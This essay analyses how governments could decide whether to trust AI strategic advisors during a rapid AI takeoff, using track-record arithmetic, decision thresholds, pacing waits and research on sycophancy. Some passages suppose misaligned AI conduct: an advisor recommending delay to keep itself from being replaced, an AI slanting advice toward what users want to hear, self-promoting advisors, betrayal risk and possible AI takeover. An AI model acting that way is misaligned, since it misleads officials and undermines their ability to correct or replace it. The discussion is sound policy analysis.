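MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, think AI is more likely than not to produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years, unless countries agree to slow it down. By their estimates, human research effort grows about 4% a year, while AI research effort was growing at least 25-fold a year. To fit a century of progress into a decade, total research effort would have to grow about 600-fold over that decade. They raise this to 10,000-fold because AI can't speed up laboratory experiments as much as thinking. Even in their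 cautious scenario, research effort grows ten-million-fold in the decade after AI matches human researchers.

They illustrate the pace by imagining that everything from 1925 to 2025 had happened in ten years. Scientists would have tested an atomic bomb about 200 days after discovering nuclear fission. The Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, thought that with only 24 hours, their course would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks".

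People and institutions would not speed up with the technology. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare the accelerated decade to a century of normal length in which everyone is awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, similarly likens governments to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a full day to say hello to another tree. Leaders with so little time to think will want to rely more on AI advice, and will have had less time to check it.

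### Decisions that cannot wait for better AI

Governments could try to postpone the hard choices until much better AI is available. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this for some problems, such as nanotechnology, which will probably come late in a takeoff, when AI can help to manage it. But governments will have to make other choices earlier.

Some dangers require only moderately capable AI. A small group could use it to take over a country or an AI company, and would then control any wiser AI that came later. Some opportunities to shape international rules also close early. Countries are already setting norms for autonomous weapons, and MacAskill and Moorhouse expected major agreements on outer space by about 2027. The last significant agreement on space has stood almost unchanged for nearly 60 years.

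Treaties and new institutions take years to negotiate, even with excellent AI help. Leaders also take time to learn what they need to know, and those in office when a takeoff begins may still be there when it ends.

The United States and China could agree to share the world's future resources only while neither knows who will win the race, because the winner would have no reason to share. Suppose each country values its share of those resources at the square root of that share, so that its first 20% is worth much more to it than its last 20%. A guaranteed 20% is then worth √0.2, or about 0.45, while a 20% chance of everything is worth 0.2. A country that thought it had a 20% chance of winning would therefore accept the guarantee, and its rival might also prefer a deal to a gamble.

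Governments can sometimes put off the decision itself. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest agreeing not to send settlement probes beyond the Solar System for now, which would leave time to use better AI to work out how to govern space. But someone still has to decide in time to ask for the delay.

### Takeoffs of ten years, three years and one year

Suppose the largest decision comes halfway through a takeoff, and officials start keeping records of an advisor on the first day. They collect 100 independent cases a year at each outcome lag. By the time of the decision, the number of resolved cases is

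100 × (years before the decision − outcome lag in years).

| Outcome lag | Ten-year takeoff | Three-year takeoff | One-year takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 492 | 142 | 42 |
| Six months | 450 | 100 | 0 |
| Four years | 100 | 0 | 0 |

Officials need 142 cases to distinguish an advisor that is right 70% of the time from a baseline of 60%.

In a ten-year takeoff, the decision comes after five years. By then officials have 100 resolved cases of slow strategic advice, which is slightly too few for that test but plenty to recognise an advisor that is right 80% of the time. They have also had time to run randomised trials of some policies and to check whether early indicators predicted the results two or three years later. If developers keep the advisor available, or its successors closely resemble it, trust could be reasonably well founded for many decisions.

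In a three-year takeoff, officials have 18 months to assess an AI advisor. In that time they can gather a solid record of its forecasts and some evidence about policies that take effect quickly. They can also test it on past decisions and study how its behaviour changes as tasks get longer. But they will not yet know the main effects of its advice on slower matters, such as a treaty or a war.

In a one-year takeoff, officials have six months to judge whether to trust an AI advisor. A widely used AI can make far more than 100 short forecasts a year, so officials could still establish that it predicts next month's events well. For outcomes that take longer to appear, they would depend on past decisions, expert panels, debates and behavioural tests. If the developer releases a new model every three months, the forecasts from the first week would come from a model two generations old by the end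 of the six months.

The behavioural tests also work less well when time is short. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research expects testing AIs on work that nobody can check to be "a huge mess" if people have only a few months, and much easier if they have a few years. The tests depend heavily on human judgement and labour, which AI can't easily replace until people already trust it with this kind of work.

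### Whether a faster world gives faster answers

The table holds the outcome lags fixed, which may be too pessimistic. If technology advances ten times as fast, its effects should show up sooner too. A forecast that AI will design a working fusion reactor within 20 years might resolve in two.

How much this helps depends on what causes the lag. Suppose a takeoff speeds up technical work tenfold and leaves human work unchanged:

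new lag = human part + technical part / 10

Suppose AI makes technical work ten times as fast but doesn't speed up legislation, negotiations, inspections or elections. If a policy's four-year lag consists of three years of technical work and one year of legislation, the lag falls to 1.3 years. If it consists of one year of technical work and three years of negotiations, inspections and elections, the lag falls only to 3.1 years. Most treaties are of the second kind. Officials would get their results about 1.3 times as fast, while the technology they were trying to regulate changed ten times as fast.

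Forecasts about AI itself can be checked quickly. In 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of a takeoff. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) scored the scenario's predictions for 2025. It estimated that, on the scenario's numerical measures, AI was progressing at about 65% of the predicted pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo later raised that estimate to 75%.

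But quick feedback didn't settle whether the scenario was too fast or too slow. By November 2026 the same group thought AI was speeding up AI research by as much as the scenario had predicted for five months later. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) had written in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecasts had hardly changed and that they felt somewhat more confident in them, but three months later they revised them sharply. Changing one's mind on new evidence is good forecasting, but a government that made a five-year plan in August would have had little warning of the change.

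Track records also become less relevant when the world changes faster. Superforecasters underestimated AI progress in earlier contests, and over the 18 months to October 2026 they and the general public underestimated it most. AI experts did better, and the leaders of AI companies were only slightly too optimistic, according to *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). Optimists will always look good after a period of unexpectedly fast progress, so this doesn't show that company leaders are better forecasters in general.

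Old cases can lose relevance so fast that waiting never produces an adequate record. Suppose a case loses half its value as evidence with every ten years' worth of change after the advisor gave the advice. At the normal pace, that half-life is ten years, but in a tenfold takeoff it is one year. However long officials keep collecting, their record can never be worth more than

(cases per year × half-life / ln 2) × 2^(−lag / half-life)

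fresh cases. With 100 cases a year and a four-year lag, the limit is about 1,090 at the normal pace and only nine in the takeoff, because each case has lost fifteen-sixteenths of its value by the time it resolves. With a six-month lag, the limit in the takeoff is 102. Nobody knows the true half-life, and it surely varies. How rivals behave in negotiations may change little, while experience of inspecting data centres could go out of date in months.

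### AI may improve first where feedback is quick

A takeoff could also produce powerful technology before good strategic advice. Wei Dai, who writes about AI safety and philosophy, argues this in a comment on Goldhaber's *Good AI Epistemics as an Offramp from the Intelligence Explosion*. Current AI systems learn much less from each example than people do, and compensate by training on far more examples. So they can become superhuman at games, mathematics and coding, where data and feedback are plentiful, while lagging in philosophy and long-range strategy.

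Feedback on programs can come much faster than feedback on strategy. A computer that checks one program a second can check more than 150 million in the five years that a single treaty takes to resolve. *RLVR might be disproportionately bad at science* notes that verifying a theory can take decades or even centuries, so parts of science may have the same difficulty as strategy.

If Wei Dai is right, an AI that can automate AI research will arrive before one that can advise well on whether to allow that automation. The evidence so far is mixed. AI has proved famous mathematical conjectures, while the best model in the *TASTE* experiment was only modestly better than chance at judging safety proposals. But AI forecasters caught up with superforecasters faster than expected, and forecasting is closer to strategy than mathematics is. Strategic thinking also doesn't have to wait for laboratory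 experiments, so fast AIs could produce a great deal of it in a month, though people would still have to find out which of it was right.

In *Increasing AI strategic competence as a safety approach*, Wei Dai (2026) is somewhat more hopeful about strategy than about philosophy. Both have "sparse or absent feedback from reality", but it is clearer what good strategy would be, and AI could build on smaller-scale strategic skills that are easier to train. Goldhaber agreed with Wei Dai that better reasoning won't outpace general capabilities by default. To change that, developers would have to change how AIs learn, invest heavily in collecting good feedback on fuzzy questions, or build elaborate systems around the models.

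### How much time there may be

In November 2026 the AI Futures Project concluded that there was probably not much time left. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They define this as roughly the point at which a company would rather keep its AI researchers and fire all the human ones than have the world's best human researchers without AI. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

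They changed their forecasts mainly because METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimated that progress at Anthropic was about twice its historical rate and attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI. But METR would not be surprised if the true rate were anywhere from 1.3 to three times the historical one, and a rate of 1.3 times would support a much less dramatic forecast.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks an AI takeover is possible within 6 to 12 months and wants a pause, and that the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030. Mowshowitz also notes that there are many sceptics. If a government signed a treaty on an AI's advice in December 2026, the treaty's five-year results would not be available until December 2031, later than any of these dates.

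Greenblatt's estimate of the necessary lead time sounds more encouraging. Lead time is how long a leading developer or country can spend on caution before a rival or another danger forces it to move ahead. He guesses that once people had handed over to AIs, the AIs would have a better than 90% chance of managing the risks with only about a month of lead time, partly because they could work very fast and gain more time.

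This 90% chance applies only if people start with AIs good enough to hand over to. If hurried testing leaves a 60% chance that the AIs are good enough, and the handover fails otherwise, the overall chance of success is 0.6 × 0.9, or 54%. Greenblatt expects people to need at least a few months to make the handover safe, so they would still need time before it even with a month of lead time afterward.

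### What a 90-day wait could add

Governments could also slow the decisions down. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for developers to slow the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work could keep up. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed legislation, including a wait of 60 to 90 days before a much stronger new model may help build the next one. Anthropic has adopted its own 14-day wait and delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, according to *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026).

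Suppose that, from the day the wait begins, officials ask a new model for 100 one-month forecasts each week. About 860 will have resolved after 90 days, compared with about 430 after 60 days and none after 14. In 90 days, officials could also convene an expert panel, test the model on several hundred past decisions and look for contradictions in its advice. But they would not yet have any policy's six-month results, and results that take four years would require a wait about 16 times as long.

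The wait would not produce a record of strategic advice, but it is meant to stop AI from improving itself too fast. It would still make trust better founded, especially if officials had prepared their tests beforehand. Another of Amodei's proposals, listed by Mowshowitz (2026) in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, might help more. Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with access like an employee's, and they might be able to examine a model's internals.

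### How much trust a decision needs

Officials who can't get full assurance still have to decide whether to follow the advice. Let G be what they gain by following it if it is right, and L what they lose if it is wrong, both compared with what they would otherwise have done. If the advice has a probability p of being right, following it is better on average when

p × G > (1 − p) × L,

which is the same as

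p > L / (G + L).

If the possible loss from following advice equals the possible gain, the advice is worth following as long as it is more likely right than wrong. If the loss is nine times the gain, the advice needs more than a 90% chance of being right, and if the loss is 99 times the gain, it needs more than a 99% chance.

Suppose officials think an advisor has a 76% chance of being right about a treaty. They should follow its advice if being wrong would do up to about three times as much harm as being right would do good. Many decisions meet that condition, including most policies that a government can try for six months and then drop, but releasing a technology that nobody could withdraw does not.

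Officials can lower the threshold by making a choice easier to reverse. Suppose a treaty would bring a gain of 1 if the advice is right and a loss of 9 if it is wrong. An exit clause might cut the loss to 2, because the country could leave if the rival cheated. It might also cut the gain to 0.8, because the rival would trust the country less. The threshold then falls from 90% to 2 / 2.8, or 71%, and the 76% advisor is good enough.

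The formula counts a catastrophe only as a larger loss, and many people would demand more certainty than it requires before risking one. Officials also have to supply a value for p, which is what they find hardest to estimate. If they can say only that p lies between 60% and 90%, they can still follow the advice when the threshold is 50%, and they should refuse when it is 99%. If the threshold falls between 60% and 90%, the formula doesn't settle whether they should follow the advice.

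### When the advice is to wait

Advice to delay usually needs much less trust. Suppose an advisor warns that a new technology is dangerous and recommends delaying it for 90 days to investigate. If the warning is right, the delay prevents a disaster, and if it is wrong, the country loses 90 days of benefits. If the disaster would be nine times as bad as the delay, G is nine times L, and the threshold is only 10%.

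Even a mediocre advisor can reach that. Suppose 2% of such technologies are dangerous, and the advisor warns about 60% of the dangerous ones and 10% of the safe ones. The chance that a technology is dangerous, given a warning, is

(0.02 × 0.6) / (0.02 × 0.6 + 0.98 × 0.1) = 11%.

Officials should therefore wait, although nearly nine out of ten warnings are false. If an advisor warned about everything, its warnings would leave the chance at 2%, so officials should ignore them.

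This makes it more plausible that strategically competent AIs might, as Wei Dai hopes, see that it is too dangerous for AI to keep improving itself and help people arrange a pause. One reply to his essay argues that this wouldn't take much strategic skill, because an AI that reasons well in general would notice how deeply the experts disagree and recommend slowing down. A government would need far less evidence to act on that advice than to act on advice to race ahead.

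But the effects of delay can be irreversible too. If a country has three months of lead time over a reckless rival, a 90-day wait uses up all of it. L then includes the chance that the rival gets there first, and the threshold could rise well above 10%. If the technology would have saved lives, people will also die during the delay. And an advisor with its own aims could recommend waiting to further those aims, for example to stop people from building the model that would replace it.

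A group loses less by delaying if its rivals also wait, so the case for delay depends heavily on whether they trust the same warning. Goldhaber worries that some groups will listen to cautious models while others race forward. Another reply to Wei Dai is that many people already understand that building superintelligence now is a bad idea but lack the power to coordinate the world. Better advice helps with coordination only if rival groups have reason to believe it.

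### Human advisors have no such record either

No human advisor has a record of 142 scored recommendations, and governments have always managed without such a record. Officials also choose their advisors largely for loyalty, shared ideology and personal acquaintance, as MacAskill and Moorhouse point out. It would be odd to reject an AI for lacking evidence that nobody demands of the human advisors it would replace.

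The threshold already allows for this, because it compares following the AI with what officials would otherwise do. Suppose a loyal human advisor is right 55% of the time and the AI 76%, and a right answer gains as much as a wrong one loses. The human is worth 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.10 per decision and the AI 0.76 − 0.24 = 0.52. Now add a 5% chance that the AI betrays the government on this decision, at a cost of B. The AI is still better if

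0.95 × 0.52 − 0.05 × B > 0.10,

which holds as long as a betrayal costs less than about eight times an ordinary gain. For most decisions the AI wins comfortably. For the few where a betrayal would be catastrophic, the human does better, if officials can be sure of the human's loyalty.

Human advisors sometimes betray governments too, but usually one at a time, while a single AI model may advise every ministry. People also have long experience of how other people go wrong. It is therefore reasonable to look for loyalty in a human advisor, though selecting for it tends to favor people who agree with the leader.

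People may choose AI advisors in the same way. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants who read advice at first preferred an advisor that shared their reasoning to one that shared their decision, by about ten percentage points. That preference almost disappeared when they chose an advisor for new tasks, as they shifted towards advisors whose recommendations fitted their values.

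*Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026) models an AI that knows more about the facts than its user and whose objective includes both accuracy and how well off the user feels. The AI therefore biases its advice towards what the user would like to believe. A naive user mistakes this bias for information. Even a sophisticated user, who can correct for the predictable part of the bias, learns less because the AI's answers respond less strongly to the facts.

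In the model, the distortion is worst when what a user wants differs from what the user believes, as when a minister wants a treaty but suspects that the rival will cheat. Better-informed users get more informative and less slanted advice, which suggests that governments should keep their own experts even if the AI knows more than the experts do.

Officials could also use the model to test an advisor without waiting for outcomes. Egorov and Sonin show that researchers who can't change the facts can still work out how strongly an AI's answers respond to them, by varying the preferences and beliefs that users state. Officials could ask about the treaty in four separate conversations, posing as a minister who does or doesn't want to sign and who does or doesn't expect the rival to comply. The rival is the same in all four, so it can't explain any difference between the answers. But an advisor's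 answers could respond strongly to its assessment of the facts even if that assessment is wrong.

Experiments so far show less damage than the model might suggest. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) reports on 1,500 people who made choices in 30 areas, some after talking to a chatbot. The chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported what the person already leaned towards, yet people's choices became less polarised on average. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which participants discussed a donation with an AI, with another person or with nobody. Participants rated the AI as more rational, trustworthy and sycophantic than the human advisors, but their donations did not differ. These results may not apply to a leader who consults the same system every day for years,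 rather than once.

### Trust that is hard to withdraw

Officials could sensibly rely on an advisor a little at first, and more as evidence comes in, if they could also cut back when the evidence turned bad. Forethought warns that what it calls trust lock-in may prevent this. People adopt tools they trust and come to trust tools that many others use, so an early, mediocre advisor could gain so many users that better ones never displace it. Its maker would also have a commercial reason to let it praise itself and disparage its rivals.

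A takeoff makes lock-in more dangerous, because officials would have little time to switch. Policy results come slowly, and by the time the first ones showed that an advisor was bad, ministries might have built their procedures around it and lost the staff who used to do its work. Officials might even ask the advisor whether to replace it. The outside inspection that Forethought recommends would help settle disputes about which systems deserve trust.

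Keeping AI advisors out of government until there is more evidence that they can be trusted may not be safer. Forethought doubts that early adoption makes bad lock-in more likely, since some tool will get the advantage of being first anyway. MacAskill and Moorhouse worry that governments will adopt AI advisors too late. At a critical moment, procurement rules or data privacy might prevent leaders from using good advice, or leaders might ignore it because they had never got used to it.

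Officials can build a track record for an advisor without relying on it, by putting real strategic questions to several AI systems and sealing the answers until the scoring date. A government that started a year before a one-year takeoff would have 18 months of records when the largest decision came, the same as if it had started on the first day of a three-year takeoff. With 100 cases a year, it would have 142 resolved one-month cases and 100 resolved six-month cases, compared with 42 and none if it had started on the first day of the one-year takeoff.

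Many of those records would concern older models and a slower world, so they would be weaker evidence than one would expect from their number. They would be more useful for checking the methods, for example whether the advisors that expert panels rated highly in January turned out by December to have given better advice. Forethought also wants people to start recording how researchers argue, because this work happens at human speed and AI may not be able to speed it up later. Finnveden gives another reason in the earlier Forethought essay: the people who will control the most advanced AI should see early how good its advice can be, so that they start investing and preparing.

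Officials can't make up for a late start by asking the questions afterwards, because by then the AI may know what happened.
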